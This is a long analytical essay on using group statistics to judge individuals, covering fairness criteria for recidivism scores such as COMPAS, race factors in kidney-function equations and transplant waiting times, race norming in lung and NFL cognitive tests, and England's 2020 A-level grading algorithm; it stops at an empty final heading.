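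Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending out identical applications under male and female names. Here they would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that there is none. But if unequal predictive value isn't unfair in hiring, and hiring doesn't differ from sentencing in this respect, it can't be unfair in sentencing either. He also describes a complaint parallel to Filbert's, in which a rejected, unqualified man objects that a larger share of the approved women than of the approved men are unqualified. By Long's standard, this man has no valid complaint, because his chance of approval would still have been 10% if he had been an unqualified woman.

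Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that a lack of calibration is not unfair when it results from different base rates, and that correcting scores to equalize error rates can serve fairness. He does not go as far as recommending such corrections to American judges, who also have to consider crime prevention and political legitimacy.

As it stands, the example doesn't contradict Hedden, who also denies that the predictive values of yes-or-no verdicts must be equal. To bring in calibration, suppose the committee has to state a probability that each approved applicant is qualified. If it ignores sex, it will say 69% for everyone, the overall rate among those it approves. Prior correction instead combines the base rate for each sex with the likelihood ratio of approval, which is 9 because 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones are approved. This gives 84% for a man and 27% for a woman,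 even if their applications are identical.

The committee can be calibrated for both sexes only if it uses a stated statistic that past sexism produced. Hedden discusses a variation in which the coins have no labels and only the room gives any clue to their chances. If he had to choose, he would be inclined to use the room rather than give up calibration. Using the room to judge a coin is easier to accept than using sex to judge a woman. But an employer who believed the 69% would be badly mistaken about the women the committee approved.

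Better evidence would ease the conflict. If the committee's error rates fell from 10% to 1%, the two figures would be 98% and 80%. In *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello and Gong used a computer simulation and found that richer information about each person improved accuracy and made predictive values more equal. Equality of error rates did not follow the same pattern, so they would give that criterion relatively little weight.

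### Base-rate tracking

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another criterion, base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) divides this into two demands, that scores not exaggerate the difference between the groups and that they not understate it. For example, if women reoffend much less often than men, it would be unfair to give the two groups similar average scores.

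Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that a fully calibrated score always satisfies the new criterion, base rate tracking, because its average in each group equals the group's base rate. Calibration and base rate tracking can conflict only under the weaker definition of calibration that Chouldechova used for COMPAS, which requires people with the same score to be re-arrested at the same rate in each group but doesn't require that rate to match the score.

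Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people who score 0.9 are re-arrested, and so are 40% of people who score 0.1.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.9 | 80 | 20 |
| People who score 0.1 | 20 | 80 |
| New arrests | 56 | 44 |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The score passes the weaker test of calibration. But the groups' base rates differ by 12 percentage points and their average scores differ by 48, so the scores make the gap between the groups look four times as large as it is.

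COMPAS shows signs of a similar exaggeration. Miconi (2017), in *The Impossibility of "Fairness"*, noticed that it flagged black defendants more often than their re-arrest rate would suggest, and white defendants less often. In ProPublica's data, it flagged about 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants, while 51% of all black defendants and 39% of all white defendants had a new arrest. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because turning scores into flags can exaggerate a difference by itself. For example, Hedden's fair predictor predicts heads for 60% of the people in room A, although only half get heads. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applied base-rate tracking to COMPAS with four measures and found significant deviations. Any such result depends partly on how researchers convert a rank from 1 to 10 into a value comparable with a re-arrest rate.

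The impossibility theorems also apply to base-rate tracking. Suppose people with the outcome have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and people without it have the same average score, *x*. The difference between the groups' overall averages is then the difference in base rates multiplied by (*y* − *x*). Base-rate tracking requires these two differences to be equal, so *y* − *x* must be 1, which means perfect prediction.

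Eva presents base-rate tracking as a group version of a principle that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, that similar individuals should receive similar scores. Applying that principle requires deciding which people are similar, and Eva asks how anyone would do this for an algorithm that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. A second algorithm could select the relevant traits, but then someone would have to check whether that algorithm was fair. Base-rate tracking avoids this problem by comparing groups on one number, the base rate, although the base rate for re-arrest depends partly on what the police do.

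The criterion is also easy to satisfy with a crude score. Stewart and colleagues give an example in which everyone in one group scores 2/3 and everyone in the other scores 1/3, matching the base rates. These scores are fully calibrated and track the base rates perfectly. A court could do the same by discarding every defendant's record and scoring people by race alone. Neither criterion rules out replacing individual evidence with a stated statistic in this way. Hedden and Eva defend their criteria only as necessary conditions, so the example doesn't refute them, but a court that checked nothing else could approve a very bad score.

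### Which groups count

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that a judge can't learn how to read a defendant's score from calibration by race, because everyone belongs to many groups. She imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8.

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
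| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, because black people and 35-year-olds with an 8 also have the outcome 80% of the time. It isn't calibrated by sex, because men with an 8 have it 92.5% of the time. A judge who concludes that Emily's 8 means 80% must assume that her race or her age is the right reference class. A judge who concludes that the same score means the same thing for everyone must assume this about every defendant. Calibration within all possible groups would require perfect prediction, because one possible group is the people whose scores were wrong. Hu adds that if judges knew the right reference class for each person, they could look up its rate and would not need calibration to reassure them.

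The problem never arises in Hedden's rooms, where each person's coin is labeled with their true chance, but Hu uses an example of Eva's to show that it does arise for base-rate tracking. Young drivers have a 3.75% risk of an accident whether their credit is good or bad. Old drivers have a 2.5% risk with good credit and a 5% risk with bad credit. An algorithm ignores age and assigns a 5% risk to drivers with good credit and a 10% risk to drivers with bad credit. If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same base rate and the same average score, so the algorithm satisfies base-rate tracking. Eva considers it fair to both age groups. Hu doubts this, because young drivers with bad credit get twice the score of young drivers with good credit, even though credit makes no difference to their risk.

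Hu's objection defeats the claim that either criterion guarantees fair treatment to each individual, but she allows that calibration may matter for other reasons. One reason is that checking calibration can reveal errors. The 25-point gap between men and women with the same score shows that the score leaves out something important. For Emily, 70% is a better estimate than 80% if it is based on enough cases. Checking calibration in more groups makes such errors rarer but can't rule them out.

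### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Loi and Heitz reject the search for one fairness criterion that fits every decision. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which in the cases they consider requires one group to end up worse off than another. In one case, a recommendation system with uncalibrated scores leaves one group worse off on average, so the lack of calibration is unfair. In the other, a decision-maker also uses uncalibrated scores, but the groups have equal error rates and neither is worse off as a result. They conclude that an example in which fairness requires calibration does not prove that fairness requires it in other decisions.

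Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly separates belief from action. Calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, and the balance between false positives and misses bears on what the judge should do. In Broward County the false positive rate was 1.6 times the miss rate for black defendants and half the miss rate for white defendants. Such a difference might mean that a court worries less about needlessly jailing black people than white people. Hellman treats it as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof. The coin example supports that caution, because the ratio of the false positive rate to the miss rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though the predictor uses the same threshold for both.

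Long also makes the decision depend on how bad each kind of error is, but wants the score to stay calibrated. If needless detention is one and a half times as bad as a mistaken release, for example, the threshold for detention should be 60%. Long thinks detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. This would probably narrow the gap in false positive rates, but the justification would be the greater harm, and the right threshold might not make the rates equal.

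In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks the whole debate focuses on the wrong thing. He questions whether courts would be right to use COMPAS even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, because they would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that are hard to understand or challenge. In his hiring example, a tool that rated video interviews gave a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass an audit for racial bias and still be useless. He thinks statistical criteria are at best signs that something may be wrong with the wider system.

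Hedden agrees that the best remedy often lies outside the algorithm. He gives the example of a congestion charge that is hard on poorer drivers, where a city can keep the charge simple and cut those drivers' taxes. Long suspects that most pretrial detention should be abolished. Abolishing it might well do more for defendants than any adjustment to a score, but until that happens, judges who set bail need to know whether and how to use a group's re-arrest rate.

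### True rates with unjust causes

Suppose a group's stated rate is true, measures offending and not just arrests, and is high because governments kept the group out of good schools and jobs. Better data won't help, because the data are already accurate. In the earlier example, a rise in the base rate from 25% to 40% moved some people's scores from 0.40 to 0.57, above the threshold for detention. If past injustice caused the rise, these people are detained partly because their group was wronged. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

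Calibration and base-rate tracking both favour the correction, whatever caused the rise. This is especially awkward for base-rate tracking, which assumes that different treatment must be justified by a relevant difference. A difference that the state created by mistreating people seems a poor justification for treating them worse. Equalized odds doesn't solve the problem, because it compares predictions with outcomes that past injustice has already affected. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that a model can satisfy either calibration or equalized odds and still preserve an existing bias. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) argues that both criteria are inappropriate when group membership influences the outcome unfairly. To apply that idea, a court would need to know which influences are unfair and how much of the difference they explain,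 and it can't learn this from scores and outcomes alone.

Hedden considers people who acquired their characteristics unfairly before being randomly assigned to rooms. He argues that the predictor is still not unfair to anyone because of their room. Race is a harder case, because it helped determine who suffered the unfairness. Hedden would first consider reparations, criminal justice reform or different thresholds for different groups, but accepts that there can be good reason to alter even a fair algorithm when such remedies are unavailable. Long thinks past injustice could justify a different threshold if it made mistakes more harmful to the group. In Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring example, past sexism caused the gap, but he says his argument would work without that cause. Loi and Heitz would ask whether using the score leaves the group worse off.

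That last question supports keeping the true rate in the prediction and making any allowance for the injustice in the decision. If a court used the scores to offer housing or job training to people above 0.50, leaving out the rise would deny help to those whom the injustice had put at risk. If it used them to detain people, it could raise the threshold to 0.60 instead. Of every 1,000 people in the group, the 280 with a score of 0.57 would then go free. About 120 of them would not offend and would avoid needless detention, but about 160 would commit another crime, and many of their victims might belong to the same disadvantaged group.

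A company that sells risk scores often can't choose the threshold, so lowering the scores may be the only adjustment it can make. But Long notes that judges who know about it can take it into account, and may reverse it.

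## Kidney tests: a group average multiplied into a person's measurement

Doctors can directly measure how well a person's kidneys work, so researchers can check how far a kidney test's estimate is from the measured value and whether adding a group average brings it closer. Courts can't properly check a re-arrest score against the crimes people commit.

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* explains that staff measure it by infusing a chemical such as iothalamate and tracking how quickly it leaves in the urine. This is too slow for routine care, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the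 kidneys remove from the blood. More creatinine in a blood sample means a lower estimate. Some people make more creatinine than others regardless of kidney health, so the estimating equations use age and sex as rough guides to how much a person makes.

### Two patients under three equations

For years, many American laboratories used an equation that a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, or CKD-EPI, published in 2009. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is:

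estimated GFR = 141 × (0.9 / creatinine)^1.209 × 0.993^age

Women have slightly different constants. If the patient was Black, the laboratory then multiplied the result by 1.159, a factor still listed in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. The collaboration published a version without race in 2021. The table applies each version to two men.

| | Man aged 57, creatinine 1.4 | Man aged 50, creatinine 3.7 |
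|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, not Black | 55 | 18 |
| 2009 equation, Black | 64 | 21 |
| 2021 equation, any race | 59 | 19 |

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the rate stays below 60 for three months, or if there are other signs of kidney damage. With the same blood test result, the first man could be diagnosed under the 2009 equation if he was white but not if he was Black. For the second man, the threshold that matters is 20. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls below it, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. A Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the figure before multiplication had dropped to 17.3. Someone losing three points a year would have needed another 11 months to fall from 20 to 17.3.

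The 1.159 multiplier is a stated statistic about how to interpret a creatinine level, not a base rate for kidney disease. The base rate would lower the estimate of kidney function, since Black Americans develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of white Americans. The multiplier is also the same for everyone in the group, so a slight Black woman of 80 and a muscular Black man of 25 both had their estimates raised by 15.9%.

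### Where the factor came from

One of the first equations, published in 1976, used data from 249 men and had no race term. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, describe how later equations came to include one. A national survey found that Black adults had more creatinine in their blood than white adults. Worse kidney function could have explained the difference, but the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study of kidney patients measured filtration directly and found more creatinine in Black patients than in white patients with the same measured rate. The study's 1999 equation raised Black patients' estimates by 18%, and a shorter version that laboratories adopted raised them by 21%.

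Fewer than 200 of the study's 1,628 patients were Black. Delgado and colleagues describe their race as self-identified, but according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, study staff assigned it without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. But other data supported the finding. The equation held up in a study of 1,703 Black patients with kidney disease. The 2009 equation drew on ten studies with 8,254 people, nearly a third of them Black, and needed a factor almost as large.

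Researchers had much stronger evidence that the difference existed than evidence for what caused it. They mostly assumed that Black people had more muscle. Hsu, Johansen and colleagues (2008), in *Higher serum creatinine concentrations in black patients with chronic kidney disease*, examined this assumption in patients on dialysis. These patients' own kidneys filter very little, so differences in their creatinine must come largely from something else. Black patients still had higher levels after the team adjusted for age, sex, diabetes, time on dialysis, height, weight and blood markers of nutrition.

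A correlation can improve predictions even if nobody can explain it, but without an explanation nobody knows where it stops applying. If body size or diet accounts for part of the difference, some Black patients should have had a much smaller adjustment and some white patients should have had one too. It is also unclear whether the factor works outside the United States, or what a laboratory should do for a patient with one Black parent. This is the reference class problem again, which American laboratories had handled by classifying each patient as "Black" or "non-Black".

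### What the 2021 revision changed

By 2020 some hospitals had dropped the factor and were calculating Black patients' estimates the same way as everyone else's. CKD-EPI compared that approach with refitting the 2009 equation to the same 8,254 people with race left out. It checked both against measured rates in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 other studies. The table shows the median errors, in the same units as the rate.

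| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The first row supports the complaint that the old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were. That result depends partly on how the studies measured filtration. When the researchers adjusted for differences in method, the old equation's estimates were accurate for Black participants and too low for the others, but the equation's error still differed by about three points between the groups.

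Dropping the factor reversed that gap, to 7.6 points in the opposite direction. By rough interpolation, a factor of about 1.11 would have given both groups the same median error. In these data, the adjustment was too large, but removing it produced a larger gap between the groups.

Refitting the equation leaves the gap at 7.6 points and only changes how the error is divided between the groups. Varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from zero to 100% moved the error from one group to the other without changing the gap. Black people made up 31.5% of the fitting data, which came from old research studies, compared with about 13% of American adults. The make-up of those studies determined which group had most of the error. A nationally representative sample would have produced an equation that was more accurate for white patients and less accurate for Black patients.

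A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology spent ten months on the question. It narrowed 26 approaches to five and compared those on criteria including accuracy, test availability, effects on care and patients' concerns. In 2021 it recommended the refitted equation. Every laboratory could adopt it immediately, it performed acceptably, and, unlike simply dropping the factor, it would not affect one group disproportionately. Cynthia Delgado, a co-chair, said in an American Society of Nephrology statement (2021) that the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor".

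### The case for keeping race

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) argues that critics overlooked an achievement of the old equation, which recommended the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured function. The old equation did this only roughly, given the three-point gap, but the new one does it less well. The new equation isn't calibrated by race, in the sense used for re-arrest scores, because an estimate of 60 now goes with a higher measured rate, on average, in Black patients than in others.

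Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would no longer count as having kidney disease. CKD-EPI estimated a smaller drop among non-Black adults, from 25.2 million to 22.0 million, and a rise among Black adults from 4.6 million to 5.2 million. Either way, far more people lose a diagnosis than gain one. Since the new equation overestimates kidney function in non-Black patients, some of those who lose a diagnosis will still have the disease.

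The objection about drugs seems to me the hardest to answer, and it applies to Black patients themselves.

Doctors use the same estimate to set doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, to decide who can safely have certain scans, and to judge who may donate a kidney. If the estimate is too low, a patient may get too little chemotherapy or go without a useful drug, and if it is too high, the dose may be toxic. An underestimate that puts a Black patient on the transplant list sooner could therefore harm the same patient during cancer treatment. A regulator who wanted earlier access to transplants could instead raise the threshold of 20 without changing the estimate.

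One reply is that the new errors are small compared with the errors every creatinine equation makes about individuals. Whether or not the equation includes race, 10% to 15% of estimates differ from the measured rate by more than 30%, so a patient with a true rate of 60 might get a result below 42 or above 78. With the new equation, the share of participants placed in the correct stage of kidney function fell from 63% to 62% for Black participants and from 69% to 67% for non-Black participants. This reply works well for a single patient but less well for a health system, where a shift of three or four points in estimated rates moves millions of people across a threshold.

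Supporters of the change also point out that Black patients' kidney disease progresses faster and that they are less likely to get a transplant, so an equation that delays their diagnosis adds to an existing disadvantage. The size of this effect is uncertain. Delgado and colleagues note that Black patients were already reaching specialists late before estimated rates came into wide use, and that researchers had not conclusively traced the disparities to the race factor.

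Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the transplant threshold sooner when their rates were estimated without the factor. This was inevitable, since removing a multiplier greater than one lowers every estimate. Researchers need measured rates near 20 to determine which estimate gave the right date, but only 14 of the 579 Black participants in CKD-EPI's test data had a measured rate below 30.

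### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, has required race-neutral estimates of kidney function since 27 July 2022. That requirement did not correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list, who might have joined it earlier under a different equation. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes the remedy. From 5 January 2023, hospitals had to search the records of their Black candidates and backdate the waiting time of anyone the old calculation had delayed.

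HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which found that 21,119 candidates had received waiting-time credit by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the credits totaled 51,061 years. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly at the start and then fell at the same pace, so the later decline probably had little to do with the credits.

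The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of those who received credit had a new kidney by the end of the study, and quotes a commentary on the study suggesting that the policy did not harm other patients. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because credit moves some people up a queue for a limited supply of kidneys and so moves others down. The overall rise in transplants during the study could have hidden a modest loss to them.

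Most Black candidates received no credit. Some had never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, and others had been tested but lacked the records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital got time back, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. The remedy therefore worked best for people who had seen doctors early and often. OPTN updated hospitals' continuing duties in 2025, but hospitals cannot submit results for tests that were never done. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund said that getting onto the transplant list remains the main difficulty.

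### A second blood test

The argument over race concerns estimates based on creatinine alone, but laboratories can also measure cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys filter from the blood and that depends much less on muscle. In 2012 CKD-EPI published an equation that used both substances. Its race factor was 1.08, an adjustment about half the size of the one in the creatinine equation, because cystatin C supplied some of the information that race had been used to approximate. An equation using cystatin C alone had no race term.

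CKD-EPI tested these equations on the same 4,050 people in 2021, along with a new version of the combined equation that left out race.

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, non-Black | Within 30% of measured rate (Black / non-Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85% / 90% |
| Creatinine, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87% / 87% |
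| Cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 85% / 89% |
| Both, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 89% / 92% |
| Both, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 91% / 91% |

With cystatin C alone, the difference between the groups is too small to distinguish from chance, so race adds almost nothing to the prediction once cystatin C is measured. The combined equation without race has a gap of three points, but in both groups it makes fewer large errors than either creatinine equation. Adding race to it would still improve estimates slightly for non-Black patients but worsen them somewhat for Black patients.

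Another team found the same pattern. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Kidney Function in CKD* (2021) found that leaving race out of creatinine equations made them less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for other influences on creatinine. Including race made no difference to the accuracy of equations that used cystatin C.

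The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm a diagnosis. Creatinine is part of the routine blood panel, but cystatin C usually requires a separate order, and not every laboratory can run it quickly or cheaply. Smoking, inflammation and steroid treatment can also distort the result. Still, for a patient whose creatinine estimate is 58 or 21, a second test is a better response to the uncertainty than debating which multiplier to use. The same is true for a patient about to start a toxic drug, although *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* cautions that the studies behind these equations typically left out people with cancer.

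### Lung capacity and the NFL settlement

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools. Lung testing is one of them, but race entered the calculation at a different point than in kidney testing. A machine directly measures the volume of air a patient blows out, and race affected only the volume that doctors expected. Many laboratories set that expected volume 10% to 15% lower for Black patients.

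Suppose a man blows 3.0 litres and the expected volume for his age and height is 4.0. He has 75% of the expected capacity, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. If the laboratory lowers the expected volume by 15% because he is Black, he has 88%, above the cut-off. A direct measurement can't settle which percentage is right, because both use the same 3.0 litres and differ only in what volume counts as healthy. If Black people have smaller average lung volumes partly because of polluted air, poverty or hazardous work, adjusting for even an accurate group average counts that damage as normal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that do not use race.

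The National Football League's concussion settlement used race to estimate a missing measurement. The settlement pays retired players with dementia, who must show that their mental abilities have declined. Few players had comparable test results from before their injuries, so doctors compared their scores with those expected of similar people. Commonly used norms set lower expected scores for Black men, so a Black player with the same score as a white player could appear to have lost less. Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020, and in 2022 a judge approved changes that removed race from the scoring. Even if the norms described the average Black man accurately, they were a poor guide to what a particular professional athlete, usually with several years of college, could do before he was hurt. A cognitive test at the start of each player's career would have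 been a much better guide.

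## England's 2020 exam grades: school history in place of pupils' own results

In March 2020 the UK government closed England's schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled that summer's exams. About 275,000 pupils were due to finish A levels, the exams that most English university applicants take at 18. Universities select largely on A-level grades, which run from A* to E, with U for a fail. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find a substitute for 718,276 missing results.

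Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and for a rank order of the pupils. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why Ofqual trusted the ranks more than the grades. In earlier research, teachers' predicted grades were right about half the time, too high a third of the time and too low a sixth of the time, but teachers were better at putting pupils in order. In 2020 they gave an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, compared with 25.2% in 2019. That share had moved by only about one percentage point the year before. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Each grade may have been reasonable on its own, but some pupils have a bad day every year, so the grades were too high overall.

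### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

Ofqual's model predicted how many of each grade a school would get, then assigned those grades to pupils using their teachers' rankings. Ofqual illustrates this with a school that had 35 pupils taking a subject.

1. **Past results.** Over the previous three years, 89 pupils at the school had taken the subject, and 42.7% of them had got a B or better.
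2. **Earlier attainment.** The exam boards compared the two sets of pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. Nationally, 38.3% of pupils with GCSEs like those of the earlier group got a B or better, compared with 43.7% of pupils with GCSEs like those of the 2020 group. That is a difference of 5.4 points. Only 89% of the 2020 group had usable GCSE records, so the model added 89% of the difference, which raised the prediction to 47.5%.
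3. **Distribution.** The same calculation for every grade gave the school three A*s, five As, nine Bs, eleven Cs, four Ds, two Es and one U.
4. **Rank.** The first three pupils in the teachers' order got the A*s, the next five got the As, and the last pupil failed.
5. **National adjustment.** The boards gave pupils notional marks, spaced evenly by rank within each grade. They then set national cut-offs to bring each subject's results into line with a national prediction, which could move borderline pupils up or down.

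At a school this size, the teachers' grades affected the result only through how they ranked the pupils. The lowest-ranked pupil was set to fail because four of the 89 earlier pupils had failed, even if the teachers expected everyone to pass. If only one of the 89 had got an A*, and the 2020 group had similar GCSEs, the model would predict an A* for 1.1% of the 35 pupils, or 0.4 of a pupil, which rounds to none. The top-ranked pupil would then get an A, however good their work, unless the national adjustment raised their grade.

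MPs asked Ofqual to publish the method before results day. According to HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), Ofqual refused because schools could then have calculated their grades immediately. They could have done so without looking at any more of their pupils' work.

Emails published by Schools Week (2021) include a warning, sent before the results came out, that the method would hurt improving schools. Ofqual had considered following each school's trend, but found that few trends lasted. Only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. Ignoring trends was therefore sensible for most schools, but bad for pupils at the few that were improving.

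### Small classes and the schools that gained

A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size with the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020, *a*, and the number over the previous three years, *b*, which is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*). Ofqual used the teachers' grades when this mean was below 5, the model's grade distribution when it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between.

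| Pupils in 2020 | Pupils in previous three years | Size | Basis for the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | Teachers' grades |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% teachers' grades, 70% model |
| 10 | 40 | 16 | Model |

Teachers' grades were generous on the whole, so pupils in small classes tended to gain. The share of A and A* grades rose by 16.5 percentage points from 2019 in music, where 69% of schools fell below the lower limit, compared with 0.5 points in psychology, where 8% did. Ofqual had expected some inflation of this kind. It could have offset this nationally by marking larger classes more harshly, but decided against lowering those pupils' grades because other teachers had been generous.

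Private schools gained most at the top grades.

| | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| State comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported that the regulator had not considered this built-in advantage. An analysis by the charity Upreach, cited in Stewart's *A-level private school subjects see 'rampant' inflation* (2020), found that grades at sixth-form colleges were about 20% more likely to be lowered than grades at private schools. Channel 4's *Did England exam system favour private schools* (2020) cautioned that small classes, an obvious explanation, might not account for the whole difference.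 The share of entries graded C or above rose slightly more at comprehensives than at private schools, which had less room to improve because 88% of their entries already reached a C.

### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested the model by predicting the 2019 results from those of earlier years. The model predicted the exact grade for 68% of entries in history, 61% in maths, 50% in further maths and 27% in Italian. Among schools with at least 10 pupils in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects.

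These tests made the task easier in an important way, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and ranked pupils by their exam marks instead. In 2020 teachers had to guess the order, and any mistakes would have made the grades less accurate. But the tests also made the task harder by applying the model even to tiny classes, where Ofqual later used teachers' grades.

Ofqual defended the model's accuracy as similar to that of ordinary marking, where an examiner and a senior examiner often disagree about a grade. The comparison favours the model because it assumes that the rankings of pupils were perfect. Also, an examiner who gets a grade wrong has at least read the pupil's answers, and the pupil can ask for a review.

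Ofqual compared its original method with a variant that put less weight on a school's past results when few pupils had produced them. The variant was slightly more accurate in all eight subjects compared. In French, for instance, it got 51.5% of grades exactly right instead of 50.0%. Ofqual chose the original because its errors were less closely related to the social make-up of schools.

In 2020 the model held grades down. The share of A and A* grades was 27.6%, ten percentage points below the share in the teachers' grades. The exam boards lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 25,000 of them by two or more grades, and raised 2.2%.

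### Why the government withdrew it

The results came out on 13 August 2020, and the government abandoned the model within days. According to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, the calculated grades "did not command public confidence", and the regulator told exam boards to reissue them. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

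Much of the anger concerned poorer pupils. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) notes that the model had cut their A* to C grades by more than other pupils', although Ofqual later found no evidence that the grading had disadvantaged them. Both findings could be right, because earlier research suggested that teachers overpredict more for disadvantaged pupils overall, and a larger cut could therefore leave the usual gap in results unchanged. But the same research found less overprediction for disadvantaged pupils with high grades, so a brilliant pupil at a school with weak results could be disadvantaged even if poorer pupils as a group were not.

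Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) examined the teachers' grades for Ofqual in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. According to TeachingTimes' summary, *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021), the grades were about half a grade higher on average than in previous years, but most of their relationships with pupils' and schools' characteristics had hardly changed. Dropping the model therefore caused substantial inflation without greatly changing which kinds of pupils did well. Some schools could still have been very generous and others very strict, even if the averages were stable.

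### Kelley's formula

A school's average can improve an estimate without replacing the pupil's own work. The standard method is a formula that Truman Kelley published in 1947, which Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give as one way to estimate an exam-taker's true score:

estimate = reliability × own score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

The true score is what a pupil would average over many similar tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pupils rather than luck on the day. Brennan and Lee use the mean of everyone who took the test. If the group is a school instead, reliability must describe differences within that school.

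Suppose true scores within a school have a variance of *V* and luck adds a variance of *L*. An estimate keeps a fraction *b* of each pupil's distance from the school's mean. Its average squared error is:

(1 − *b*)² × *V* + *b*² × *L*

The first part is the error from shrinking real differences, and the second is the error from luck that remains in the estimate. The total is smallest when *b* = *V* / (*V* + *L*), which is the reliability. With *V* = 100 and *L* = 25, the reliability is 0.8, and Kelley's estimate has an average squared error of 20, compared with 25 for the pupil's own score and 100 for giving every pupil the school's average.

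Now take two pupils who both score 70, one at a school averaging 50 and the other at a school averaging 65. With a reliability of 0.8 at both schools, the estimates are:

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 65 = 69

The first estimate is lower because many more pupils at the first school have a true score of 65 than of 75, so a pupil who scores 70 there is more likely to have had a good day than a bad one. If scores follow the usual bell curve, pupils who score 70 at that school have an average true score of 66.

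### Why the first pupil can still object

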